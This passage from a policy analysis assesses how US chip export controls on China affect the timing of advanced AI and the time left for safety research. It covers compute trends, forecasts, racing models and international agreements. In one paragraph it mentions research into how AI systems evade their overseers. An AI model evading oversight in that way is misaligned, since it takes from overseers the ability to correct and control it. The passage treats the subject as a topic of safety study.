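Liang's comments in 2024 suggest that the leaders had little to learn at the time. He called V2 "quite ordinary" by the standards of American innovation, and thought it had surprised Americans because it came from a Chinese company. He also estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best for the same result. He attributed half of that gap to model design and training, and half to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek may have closed the gap since, but its early success was largely in catching up on efficiency.

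A single useful method can advance the frontier only by a limited amount. On RAND's trend for algorithmic progress, a technique that cuts the computing needed for training by a fifth equals about two and a half months of progress. The leaders gain less if they had already found something similar in private, which RAND suggests is possible. Several such techniques could still add up to a larger advance.

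The restrictions may even have reduced the number of methods that Chinese developers publish. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's researchers can spend about half their time on projects they choose, if computing power is available. With more chips, they could test more ideas. Liang's reasons for publishing results have little to do with the ban. He has said openness earns DeepSeek respect and helps it attract talent.

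Chinese progress can also affect the frontier without supplying technology, by leading American companies to spend more or release models sooner. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 an "AI Sputnik moment", and its release sent technology shares down sharply. Whether this alarm speeds up the leading companies depends on how much faster they can go, since they were already competing hard with one another.

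## How much the restrictions shift the date of advanced AI

OpenAI has been roughly quadrupling its computing power every year. At that pace, a developer with 10 per cent less computing power than it planned for would make up the difference in about four weeks. Seemingly large changes in chip supply can therefore shift the date of advanced AI only slightly. The changes also take effect at different times. Chips kept out of China can contribute to an American model within a year or two, while research that a chip designer cancels today would not have produced better chips for several years.

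### How fast chips and methods are improving

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, as developers have used more and better chips and trained for longer, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

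The *Compute Forecast* in AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year because chip production would grow 1.65-fold and the efficiency of each chip 1.35-fold. The actual stock roughly tripled in 2025.

Chips' performance per dollar has also improved faster than that forecast assumed. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, though it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. The longer-term rate is similar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every five years, far more slowly than their performance, which implies about 41 per cent more 16-bit performance per dollar each year. The computing power sold each quarter doubles about 1.3 times a year. Better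 performance per dollar accounts for a little under 0.6 of those doublings, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, and the five best-equipped laboratories probably had less than half. If the two companies started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the supply.

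Progress in methods is much harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three or four each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for this factor, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the factor between 16 and 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025.

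MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the resources needed to match an existing capability fall. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can train on the output of the leaders' models. All these estimates also rest on limited data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks soon become too easy to measure progress, and some calculations assume that every lab has equally good methods.

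### Whether better methods need more chips

A chip shortage is more serious if it also slows the improvement of methods. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. Better training data probably explains much of the gain. Developers now filter their data heavily and use existing models to write more of it.

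Some methods also become more valuable as training runs grow. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of a million billion calculations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If that trend continued up to the size of run common among leading models a few years ago, the advantage would be more than 20,000 times. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates the results across five orders of magnitude. But if the pattern is even roughly right, some of the apparent progress from new inventions comes from using a few old ones in larger runs, and a developer with fewer chips would benefit less from them.

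Researchers also need chips to test ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that only the computing power available for experiments limits progress in methods. This assumption is probably too strong, since good researchers and data also matter, but it is useful because it gives the largest delay that a given shortage of chips could cause.

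### From a shortage to a delay

Suppose a developer's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and a restriction leaves it short by a fraction x. It has 1 − x of what it would have had, and it reaches the level it would have had today once further growth has made up the difference. That takes t years, where G^t × (1 − x) = 1, so:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(G)

If effective compute grows fourfold each year (G = 4), a 5 per cent shortfall delays advanced AI by about two weeks and a 20 per cent shortfall by about two months. A gain of y brings the date forward by ln(1 + y) / ln(G) years, so 10 per cent more effective compute saves 25 days.

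The choice of G depends on where better methods come from. If they depend entirely on computing power, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a laboratory whose chips all arrive a month late will run its experiments and training, and make its discoveries, a month late. G should then be the growth in computing power alone, and x the shortage of chips. If methods improve at the same pace however many chips a laboratory has, they help make up the shortage, and G should also include their improvement. With training compute growing fivefold and methods improving tenfold, G would be 50.

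| Yearly growth (G) | Where the figure comes from | 5 per cent less | 20 per cent less | 10 per cent more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Training compute, plus methods that improve regardless | 5 days later | 21 days later | 9 days earlier |
| 5 | Training compute alone | 12 days later | 51 days later | 22 days earlier |
| 4 | OpenAI's total computing power | 14 days later | 59 days later | 25 days earlier |
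| 2.5 | Computing power of new chips sold | 20 days later | 89 days later | 38 days earlier |

The bottom row is a reasonable guess for the 2030s, when the leading laboratories may no longer be able to grow by taking a larger share of the chip supply. The same percentage shortage would then cause a longer delay than it does now.

These delays assume a shortage that stays the same size. If a restriction instead lowers the growth rate of computing power, the delay keeps getting longer. If a laboratory's computing power grows 3.8-fold a year instead of fourfold, for example, an advance that would have taken two years arrives 28 days late. At the slower growth of the 2030s, the same 5 per cent reduction in the annual growth factor, from 2.5 to 2.375, would delay an advance 14 years away by 10 months.

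Whitfill and colleagues studied much larger slowdowns. They used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

In the model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of methods A, so Y = F(A × C). Methods improve according to dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the computing power used for experiments. A larger β means that ideas become harder to find as methods improve, and a larger λ means that more experiments help more. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a laboratory always splits its computing power between experiments and training in the same proportions, and its time horizon and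 computing power both grew at steady rates in the past, then the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. For example, if the laboratory went from quadrupling its computing power every year to doubling it, the growth rate of its time horizon would halve, because its computing power would double once a year instead of twice.

Whitfill and colleagues then checked part of this against two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay the same while training compute varies. As the model predicts, time horizons rose with compute along much the same line in both families, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this decisive.

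The forecast used OpenAI's spending plans, under which the company's computing power keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. It projects that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time will arrive seven years later than the past trend implies. The delay is longer for the more demanding milestone because more of the wait for it comes after growth slows.

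The restrictions seem unlikely to cause a slowdown anywhere near that large. But the forecast shows why a small effect on the growth of chip supply could eventually matter more than a large one-off change in who gets the chips.

It would not apply if AI systems took over AI research and improved their own methods quickly without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility. Epoch AI considers it plausible but very uncertain, partly because methods that work best at large scale would leave even automated researchers short of computing power. If it did happen, restrictions would matter mainly by changing when it started. Progress afterwards would be so fast that a 10 per cent shortage of chips might cause a delay of only days.

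### When each effect arrives

Redirecting chips has the fastest effect. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and later that year said it needed only weeks. Those times apply only if a building is ready, and the largest data centres take about two years to build. Developing a model on the new chips then takes roughly another six to 18 months.

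The effects of lost research take longer to appear. Engineers need about two years to design a chip after settling what it should do, and toolmakers work further ahead. French exporters' patents rose two to five years after their markets grew, and turning a patent into a product takes more time. If Nvidia or ASML cut research in 2027, AI developers would probably notice little before about 2030.

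Because of this delay, full factories can be a misleading sign of how the restrictions affect progress. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) accepts that losing Chinese customers may not reduce output while factories are at capacity, but argues that research can still suffer because it depends on sales expected years ahead. It proposes that the government give restricted industries tax credits for research. The credits would give chip firms more reason to keep investing while American laboratories still got the redirected chips, so the restrictions would be more likely to speed up the frontier.

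Limits on chipmaking tools take even longer to have an effect. The Dutch government blocked China's first EUV machine in 2019, and by about 2023 the lack of such machines was clearly holding SMIC back. Any effect on AI models would have come a year or two after that.

A rival chip industry would take the longest to build. Even if the Shenzhen laboratory's EUV prototype produces working chips by 2030, factories will need years more to install enough reliable machines, and Chinese firms would still have to surpass what ASML and TSMC can already do.

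China's AI progress may slow once it reaches the frontier, even if it has been catching up quickly, because its developers would no longer have a leader to learn from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to slow AI development. In the model, a follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the follower overtakes the leader, it loses that second source of progress.

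### When people expect advanced AI

If advanced AI is two years away, redirection will have had time to act by then, but most of the other effects will not. All of them will have had time if it is 15 years away. People who know the field well disagree about the date by more than the 13 years between these cases.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two or three years, *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, thinks "minimal AGI" is more likely than not before 2028 and provisionally puts the chance at 65 per cent, Digg reported in November.

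Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, though he still saw about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among respondents told to assume that this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events.

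These milestones differ, so the forecasters may disagree less than it appears from their dates. A system could meet Legg's definition years before AI beats good professionals in every office job. Hassabis and Legg also help run a company that benefits if people believe AI is close, though that doesn't make them wrong.

The debate over export controls involves the same disagreement. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) cites Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If it is accelerating, they want controls as tight as the government can enforce. Brookings answered that progress had levelled off, so looser controls made sense. That now looks wrong, because the best models have gained 14 points a year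 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### Models in which strict controls backfire

Some researchers have used game theory to model how firms and governments would respond to controls. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) models a market in which one advanced supplier sells a vital component to two manufacturers. It normally keeps two less advanced suppliers out of the market by offering a better deal. If its government bans sales to one of the manufacturers, that manufacturer has a reason to pay for one of the excluded suppliers to improve. Once the manufacturer and its new supplier have both invested, the manufacturer has no reason to return to the old supplier when the ban ends, unless the old supplier cuts its price far enough.

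The ban therefore leaves the leading supplier poorer and can leave the target better off. The government can prevent this only if nearly every potential supplier cooperates, either by joining with the leader or because its own government joins the ban. Park based the model on Japan's 2019 limits on sales of chipmaking materials to South Korea, which helped Korean firms find new suppliers. The model is a good argument against the United States restricting tools on its own while Japan and the Netherlands keep selling them.

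The model is less informative about the global frontier. Its leading supplier never looks for other customers, so redirection can't happen. New suppliers always remain less advanced than the leader, so when the policy backfires, it changes who makes money without improving the best available component. If the leader's lower profits also reduced its research, which the model leaves out, the frontier would slow.

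*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a Stackelberg model, in which the United States moves first and China responds. The United States uses its lead in chips to force China into costly choices. The two models differ largely because Park's lets new suppliers enter the market, which hardly matters for the most advanced chips over two years but matters a great deal over 15.

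*GPS-Bench* (2026) replaces the equations with language models. Thirteen AI agents played governments, chip firms, laboratories and other groups affected by the October 2022 controls. Most of them, including the agents for American and Chinese chip firms, wanted to adjust the controls. The agents for Taiwan and China's government wanted to keep them, the latter because it could use them to justify self-reliance. When the agents could propose joint projects, they formed 77 coalitions, none with both American and Chinese members, and put their money into two separate chip industries. This is weak evidence, since each agent started from a description of what its real counterpart had said and done, but it gives a coherent picture of how controls could lead to two sets of factories and more duplicated research.

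### A forecast for 2028 and 2040

The following forecast compares a world where the restrictions continue in roughly their present form with one where the United States and its allies never imposed any. It assumes that American laboratories reach advanced AI first in both worlds, and it ignores the possibility that the restrictions make companies or governments race harder. "Low" means the least delay. Each low or high case combines assumptions that all shift the estimate in the same direction, so the truth is probably closer to the central case.

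The estimate for the near date, the end of 2028, assumes that leading laboratories' computing power grows fourfold a year and that the restrictions keep 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power out of China. The 10 per cent is lower than the 24 per cent of Nvidia's output that China might have bought in a free market, because Beijing favours domestic chips and Chinese companies have rented or smuggled many of the Nvidia chips they would still want. The estimate also assumes that the leading laboratories get their usual share of whatever other customers receive, and that methods improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and depend on computing power.

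| Assumption for the end of 2028 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld chips that go to other customers | All: 28 days earlier | Two-thirds: 19 days earlier | One-third: 10 days earlier |
| Chips the laboratories lack because China has no EUV machines | None | 2 per cent: 5 days later | 8 per cent: 22 days later |
| Delay to better chips from lost research | None | Half a month: 4 days later | Two months: 18 days later |
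| Effect on Chinese methods that the leaders adopt | One more, saving a fifth of training compute: 31 days earlier | None | Fewer, losing savings of 7 per cent: 10 days later |
| **Net effect** | **About two months earlier** | **About 10 days earlier** | **About 40 days later** |

The two-thirds in the top row is a judgement. Nvidia has customers waiting, which suggests a high figure, but suppliers would have built more chips to fill some of the Chinese orders. The figures for chips that China can't make are guesses. If competition from SMIC had led Western firms to cut their output by more than SMIC added, this row would show an earlier date.

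The figures for lost research come from the earlier estimates of how firms respond to smaller markets. They are small because toolmakers' sales to China rose after 2022 and Nvidia had other buyers. A one-month delay in chips delays AI by only about nine days, because better chips account for less than a third of the growth in the laboratories' computing power.

For 2040, computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and methods improve about 2.3-fold because fewer new chips are available for improving them. Factory owners have had time to match capacity to demand, so redirection has mostly faded.

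| Assumption for 2040 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chips for the laboratories from redirection | 5 per cent: 19 days earlier | None | None |
| Effect of the restrictions on the chips available to the laboratories from all factories | 10 per cent more: 38 days earlier | 3 per cent fewer: 12 days later | 10 per cent fewer: 42 days later |
| Arrival of better chips | Six months sooner: 79 days earlier | Three months later: 40 days later | 11 months later: 146 days later |
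| Effect on Chinese methods that the leaders adopt | Savings of a fifth: 47 days earlier | None | Losing savings of 7 per cent: 15 days later |
| **Net effect** | **About six months earlier** | **About seven weeks later** | **Nearly seven months later** |

In the low case, a large Chinese industry adds to the world's supply and does enough original work to improve chips everywhere. In the central case, frontier chip research is 3 per cent lower from now on, and in the high case it is 10 per cent lower. Even the high case is milder than ITIF's hypothetical break with China, because firms in other countries would take over much of the lost business and some of the research.

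The entries for methods assume that new Chinese discoveries keep coming. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a single outside discovery would lose its value to the leaders over time, because they would soon have found other improvements through their own experiments.

Some assumptions change the size of the results more than their direction. If methods improved at the same pace regardless of computing power, the effects of chips in both tables would shrink by about half. If the restrictions kept 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power out of China, the central estimate of the redirection effect for 2028 would be 41 days instead of 19.

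The assumption most likely to reverse the result for 2028 is the share of withheld chips that reach other customers. In the central case, the restrictions speed up AI as long as that share is above about a third. Below that, the missing chips and lost research slow AI more than the redirected chips speed it up. The share was probably well above a third during the shortages of 2026, but a sharp fall in AI spending could quickly lower it.

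The result for 2040 depends most on whether Chinese firms do original work on chips. The central case assumes that they mostly catch up rather than invent. If the restrictions led them to inventions that brought better chips forward by more than about four months, advanced AI would arrive earlier instead of later. Chinese chipmakers have shown little sign of such inventions so far, but they have been under serious restrictions for only a few years, and the forecast covers another 14.

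## What the restrictions do to the time available for safety work

Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. Supporters and critics of the restrictions both say that the policy they favor would give this research more time, but "more time" can mean three things. It can mean more calendar time before someone builds a dangerous system. It can mean a larger lead for a cautious developer, which could then slow down more before a rival overtook it. Or it can mean more useful safety work each month, which depends partly on researchers' computing power and on how capable the models they study are.

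### How a restriction can give time and take it away

Suppose the leading American laboratory will build a dangerous system in 24 months, and its nearest Chinese rival in 30. Two possible restrictions would each delay the rival by three months. A ban on selling chips to China gives the American laboratory 10 per cent more computing power, because the laboratory buys some of the chips that China can't. A ban on selling chipmaking tools leaves the world with fewer chips, so the laboratory has 5 per cent less computing power. For the table, suppose also that effective compute grows fourfold a year and that the laboratory always gives safety research the same share of its chips.

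| Case | Calendar time | Lead | Computing power for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 24 months | 6 months | 100 |
| Chip ban | 23.2 months | 9.8 months | 110 |
| Tool ban | 24.4 months | 8.6 months | 95 |

The chip ban shortens the calendar time available for safety research but gives researchers more to work with, and the tool ban does the opposite. Both bans lengthen the laboratory's lead. Under the chip ban, the laboratory would have to give up about a fifth of its additional lead to restore the calendar time the world lost.

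The last column probably overstates what more chips do for safety. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety researchers compete with capability research and paying customers for the chips they need to train and test models. But safety researchers also need time to think, check one another's results and learn from mistakes. In the paper's model, Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that quadrupling safety's share of the chips makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

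How a laboratory divides its chips may therefore matter more than a 5 or 10 per cent change in how many it has. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence. Gan's example laboratory gives 5 per cent of its chips to safety, 50 per cent to capability research and 45 per cent to customers. In a scenario that assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, moving chips from customers to safety early on cuts that chance to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. A laboratory could therefore do much more safety work without any change in the restrictions.

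Safety researchers also need capable models to study. They can't examine how a system evades its overseers until a system can do so, so a month of research shortly before the dangerous stage may be more useful than a month now. Some researchers hope that AI will eventually do much of the safety work, which would make those later months even more useful. That plan works only if the first systems able to do this work are trustworthy enough to use.

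### Whether a leader would spend its lead on caution

Supporters of the controls argue that a wide lead over China makes it easier to be cautious. In an essay from May 2026, Anthropic attributes part of the American lead in computing power to export controls and urges the United States not to waste it. Anthropic expects that if China were almost level, companies and governments would feel pressure to release models faster and regulate them less. With a comfortable lead, a laboratory could hold back a model that did badly in safety tests. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

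*Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates how much time hardware restrictions might add. In its main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, or halving the growth of its research capacity, adds 1.3 to 1.5 months. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, the chance of a catastrophe happening anywhere falls from 29 to 28 per cent. If the leader also pauses for the added weeks, it falls to 24 per cent. With no pause at all, it is 80 per cent. These probabilities again come from an assumed scenario, but nearly all the benefit in it comes from pausing and very little from a longer lead.

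The leader may also lose less by slowing down than it fears. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, against a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If that is right, American laboratories can already take those precautions and stay ahead, and a wider lead would matter mainly if they wanted to pause for a long time.

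The main objection is that a country's lead over other countries doesn't give any one of its laboratories a lead over the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, and whichever is ahead may lead by only weeks. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal laboratories developing AI from the point where it automates coding to the point where it surpasses top human experts. A laboratory that slows down makes all three safer, but it alone becomes less likely to win the market. In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance.

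Gan set the model up to produce the 18 months and the 75 per cent, so they aren't evidence about real laboratories. The model is more useful for comparing policies. The restrictions' central effect in 2028, bringing advanced AI forward by about 10 days, would raise the 75 per cent by less than one percentage point, even if all 10 days came out of those 18 months. A common rule would lower it by 69 percentage points. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it wouldn't slow the race.

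Keeping chips from China does not ease competition among American laboratories, and could intensify it if the laboratories in second and third place get many of the redirected chips. Redirection also works like a subsidy to American developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that subsidizing a developer who takes safety much more seriously than its competitors typically makes everyone safer, but if that developer is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes disaster more likely. Supporters of the controls therefore need to show more than a modest difference between American and Chinese safety practices.

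### What laboratories and people do when they are ahead

Laboratories have sometimes delayed releases when they were ahead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before release. Anthropic has said that it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between it and other public systems had narrowed. Google kept chatbots from the public until ChatGPT appeared, then opened access to Bard less than four months later. *The New York Times* reported at the time that Google was preparing to accept more risk in releasing AI.

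These cases fit the idea that developers are more patient when leading than when trailing. But all three companies delayed releasing a finished model, and they could keep working on the next one. OpenAI also disbanded the team behind its 20 per cent pledge within a year, while it was still among the leaders. A few episodes from 2022 to 2024 don't show what a laboratory would do with more money at stake.

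Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the idea on 338 people, who played a game in pairs. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

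The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. Being ahead made players more careful if both players had just chosen Safe, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The effect disappeared for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

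This is weak evidence that being ahead makes developers more cautious, since the players weren't running companies and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The more consistent result is a warning that those who are behind may take more risks. A restriction that pushes Chinese developers further behind may therefore make them less careful, even as it makes the leader more careful.

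### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors and the distance between them affect safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

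Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can catch up only by lowering its own to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to the second team on average. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by lowering its safety level. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

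More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, where *e* measures how much the team minds a rival winning. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, so with *n* teams the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. These figures rise to 67 and 83 per cent when every team knows everyone's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risk. However, if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much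 more than risk-taking, more teams make a disaster less likely. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The model supports arguments both for and against the restrictions. If a restriction widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if it also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level stays at 0.4. The model measures the lead over the second-best team, so holding China back doesn't change the lead if that team is American.

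Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, such as the same enmity between every pair of teams and a single choice of safety level. A more serious limit for the debate about restrictions is that the leader in their model earns nothing by finishing early. Its only reason to reduce safety is to stay ahead of the second team, so it always responds to a wider lead by choosing more safety. A real laboratory has investors and customers who want its next AI system soon, and the model can't be used to predict whether such a laboratory would respond the same way.

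### Whether progress held back now returns as a jump

Some critics of slowing AI warn of an overhang, a stock of chips or methods that builds up while something holds capabilities back and then allows a sudden jump. They are usually thinking of a pause in training. If chip production continues and computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that stops for a year restarts with four times as much, which doubles the speed of its research in Gan's models. Safety researchers would have gained a year, but would then have less time to find problems at each new level of capability.

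Hardware restrictions create less of this kind of overhang, since neither a tool ban nor a chip ban leaves a stock of unused processors. Lifting a tool ban would also have little effect for years, because companies would first have to build factories.

Chinese developers could still accumulate methods that they lack the chips to exploit. If a company with a twentieth of the leaders' computing power suddenly matched them, it would gain more than two years of growth at once, at a growth rate of fourfold a year. No supplier could deliver that many chips quickly while other customers were waiting, so the company would probably catch up over several years. Its catching up would do more to threaten a leader that had planned a slow, careful final stage than to speed up the frontier.

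A jump at the frontier is more likely to come from a new method, because the leading laboratories already have the chips to use it. The transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If a shortage of chips led a Chinese developer to publish a comparable method, American laboratories could apply it at full scale within months. But the shortage also limits experiments, which makes such a discovery less likely.

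Even a pause with a large overhang can leave people safer if researchers use it well. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a 24-month pause in which both countries continue their safety research while computing power keeps growing. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 80 to 7 per cent, provided the danger ends once the first country finishes. If the follower's less careful project remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance is 79 per cent. In this model, the follower's actions after the leader finishes matter far more than the faster progress that follows a pause.

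### Counting chips under an international agreement

An agreement between governments could change the calendar time available for safety work far more than the restrictions do directly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If a deal gained ten years, changing its chance of success by one percentage point would change the expected delay by about five weeks, more than three times the central estimate of the restrictions' direct effect in 2028. The restrictions' effect on the chance of a deal could therefore matter more than their effect on chip supply.

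*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for such a deal. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth of chips in one place (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better methods. Otherwise the computing needed for a given capability would fall to a third of its previous level each year, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips.

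Under this plan, coalition members would refuse to sell chips or tools to countries that stayed out, and would offer one another access to AI infrastructure. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Existing controls have given governments some practice, and the location tracking in the Chip Security Act would give them more. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so they consider China's participation essential.

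Export controls encourage China to build a supply chain that foreign inspectors know little about. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it doesn't help much that Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, so hiding about 0.1 per cent of it would be enough. Smuggling causes a similar problem with American chips, because smuggled chips may lack the paper trail that a Chinese company's legal purchases leave.

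Chinese factories could be monitored, since they are large and use a lot of electricity, and inspectors could visit them if Beijing agreed. Chips made before anyone began counting would be harder to find. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Chips that measure their own use, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari warns that chipmaking may have spread to more countries by then. If the restrictions speed up that spread, they shorten the time in which a few governments could insist on such features.

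The United States could also offer to relax the restrictions in return for Chinese restraint. In 2025 it lifted a control on chip-design software in exchange for supplies of magnets. But Chatham House considers chip controls a poor bargaining tool because of smuggling, better methods and Washington's changes of policy. China's government has also discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it may not value more of them much. Access to the newest chips or to EUV machines would be a stronger offer, but the United States would give up much of its lead by making it.

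A contest over chips may also make governments less willing to regulate AI at home. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop safety rules because they fear losing to a rival. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that China would win without it. Abiri argues that such sacrifices can't produce a lasting advantage, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But a small gap in test scores can correspond to a lead of many months, and a government can restrict chip sales while regulating its own laboratories. Even so, officials who justify the restrictions as part of a race make it harder to argue for rules that would slow their own side.

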